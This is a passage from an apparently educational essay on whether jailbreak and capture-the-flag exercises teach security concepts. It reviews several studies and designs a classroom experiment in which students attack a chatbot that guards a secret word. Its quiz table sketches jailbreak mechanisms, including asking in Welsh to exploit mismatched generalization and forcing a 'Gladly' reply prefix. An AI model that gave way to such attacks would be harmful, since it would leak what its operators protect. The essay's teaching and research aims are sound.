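That difference is far too small to show which course was more effective. Combining the two published confidence intervals gives a 95% range for the true difference from about 1 point in favour of the defence course to about 1.8 points in favour of the attack course. Given the spread of the scores, a study would need roughly 400 students in each course to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.41 points. Mink also found it hard to keep the content of the courses separate, because both groups had to learn enough to attempt the final test. Any overlap would have made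 their scores more alike.

Students who already knew a fair amount scored higher in the attack course than in the other course (6.82 points against 5.96), while those who knew little scored almost the same in both (5.41 and 5.45). Each of these groups had only about ten students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the pattern held up, it would matter for jailbreak exercises, which teachers often use with beginners. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, also report only "a tendency" in favour of teaching attacks.

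*Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (Cole, 2022) compared capture-the-flag exercises, in which students find their own way to a secret string, with step-by-step exercises in an introductory security class. Students found the capture-the-flag exercises significantly more motivating, but their scores on the related exam questions did not differ significantly. Cole concludes that the capture-the-flag format increases motivation without reducing learning. Because students did practical work in both formats, the results are evidence about the effect of letting students find their own route, as most jailbreak exercises do, rather than the effect of attacking.

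Leune and Petrilli (2017), in *Using capture-the-flag to enhance the effectiveness of cybersecurity education*, surveyed undergraduates before and after a contest and reported more engagement, better skills and greater confidence. Their survey has the same weakness as Baldwin's. Overall, a teacher can expect a jailbreak exercise to motivate a class, but has little reason yet to expect it to raise test scores more than other good practical work would.

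The evidence on misuse is less comforting than Heverin's. *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* analyses logs of students' malicious activity and survey answers, and concludes that students who have learned to attack systems may be at high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour. Logs are better evidence than what students tell their teacher, but showing that the labs caused the behaviour would require similar logs from students who hadn't taken them. A later chapter, *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, repeats the warning but recommends keeping the labs and teaching ethics alongside them.

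A secret-word game probably carries less risk than a lab on breaking into computers. The Baldwin exercise falls somewhere between the two, because a student who succeeds gets a keylogger they could misuse. Having students try to get a harmless output instead would avoid this.

### A direct test of the four ideas

None of these studies tests whether students understand the four ideas. Heverin asked about confidence, and Phan and colleagues asked about the broad aims of a course. One of the 17 categories at Virginia Tech is prompt injection, but none is about why it works. The graduate students' quiz may have included relevant questions, but an average for the whole quiz can't show how students answered those questions. Mink and Cole studied conventional computer security.

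A teacher with a large enough class could run a direct test in a few sessions:

1. Every student answers four questions, one on each idea, and rates their confidence in each answer.
2. A random half of the class spends 50 minutes attacking a chatbot that guards a secret word.
3. The next day, the other half watches recordings of those sessions. Each watcher follows one attacker's messages and the chatbot's replies at the original speed.
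4. Both halves get the same 20-minute explanation of the four ideas.
5. Everyone answers a second version of the questions, with new examples.
6. Six weeks later, everyone answers a third version without warning.

When each watcher is paired with an attacker, both see the same failures and successes. The main difference is that the attacker chooses what to try next. A teacher who can't record the sessions could give the comparison group a written account of the attacks and enough discussion time to make the two lessons equally long.

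The questions should describe cases that students haven't seen, so that they can't simply repeat the explanation. For example:

| Idea | Question | A good answer | A tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input space is too large to test | A shop tried 10,000 prompts on its chatbot, and none revealed a discount code. Can it promise that no prompt will? | No. Failures are probably rare among prompts like those, but someone searching for one could still find it. | Yes, because 10,000 is a lot. (Or: the test was worthless.) |
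| Mismatched generalization | Two models learned from English examples to keep a recipe secret. Asked in Welsh, the larger one reveals it and the smaller one writes nonsense. Why might the larger one be less safe here? | It understands Welsh from pretraining, but its training in refusal may not have reached Welsh. | The smaller model is better at keeping secrets. |
| Competing objectives | A chatbot refuses to reveal a word, but does so when told to begin its reply with "Gladly". What might explain this, and how could you check? | Following the instruction made a refusal less likely. Try a neutral opening of the same length, many times. | The chatbot liked being asked nicely. |
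| Image classifiers showed related weaknesses | A classifier copes with heavy random noise but fails after a much smaller, chosen change. Why? What would differ in an attack on a chatbot? | The chosen changes all push towards a wrong label, while random ones mostly cancel. An attack on a chatbot needn't be small or hidden. | The picture had become too blurred. |

Two people should mark each answer from 0 to 2, without knowing which group the student was in or when they wrote it. The maximum total is 8 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 64 students in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Baldwin's 12 students would be far too few, but the course at Virginia Tech would be large enough.

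Researchers should report the results for each idea as well as in total, because a single exercise is unlikely to teach all four equally well. A student who fails thirty times and then succeeds has experienced the first idea directly. The last question is partly a check, because students in a secret-word game don't attack pictures. If the attackers also score higher than the watchers on that question, the exercise may have made them listen more closely to the explanation.

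The possible results would mean different things for a teacher:

- If the attackers do better on both later tests, choosing the attacks teaches something that watching them doesn't, and the exercise is worth the class time.
- If the attackers are ahead at first but not after six weeks, the benefit is short-lived. If they pull ahead only after six weeks, attacking mainly helps students remember.
- If both groups improve by the same amount, a recording may be enough. This needs a narrow confidence interval, because a small study can miss a useful difference, as Mink's may have done. A teacher might still prefer the exercise because students enjoy it.
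- If the watchers do better, the attackers were probably too busy trying to win to think about why anything worked. The teacher could have them write down a prediction before each message.
- If neither group improves, the explanation or the questions need work, and the comparison can't say much about attacking.
- If the attackers become more confident but no more accurate than the watchers, then a rise in confidence like the one at Baldwin is poor evidence of understanding.

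The teacher could also borrow the method of *Aware but Unprepared* and test students without their realising it. Later in the term, students would read a company's report on a chatbot that stopped all 50 attacks on an old list, then write a short recommendation on whether to use it. The task wouldn't mention attackers who adapt. The teacher would then count how many students in each group ask what would happen if someone tried an attack that wasn't on the list.
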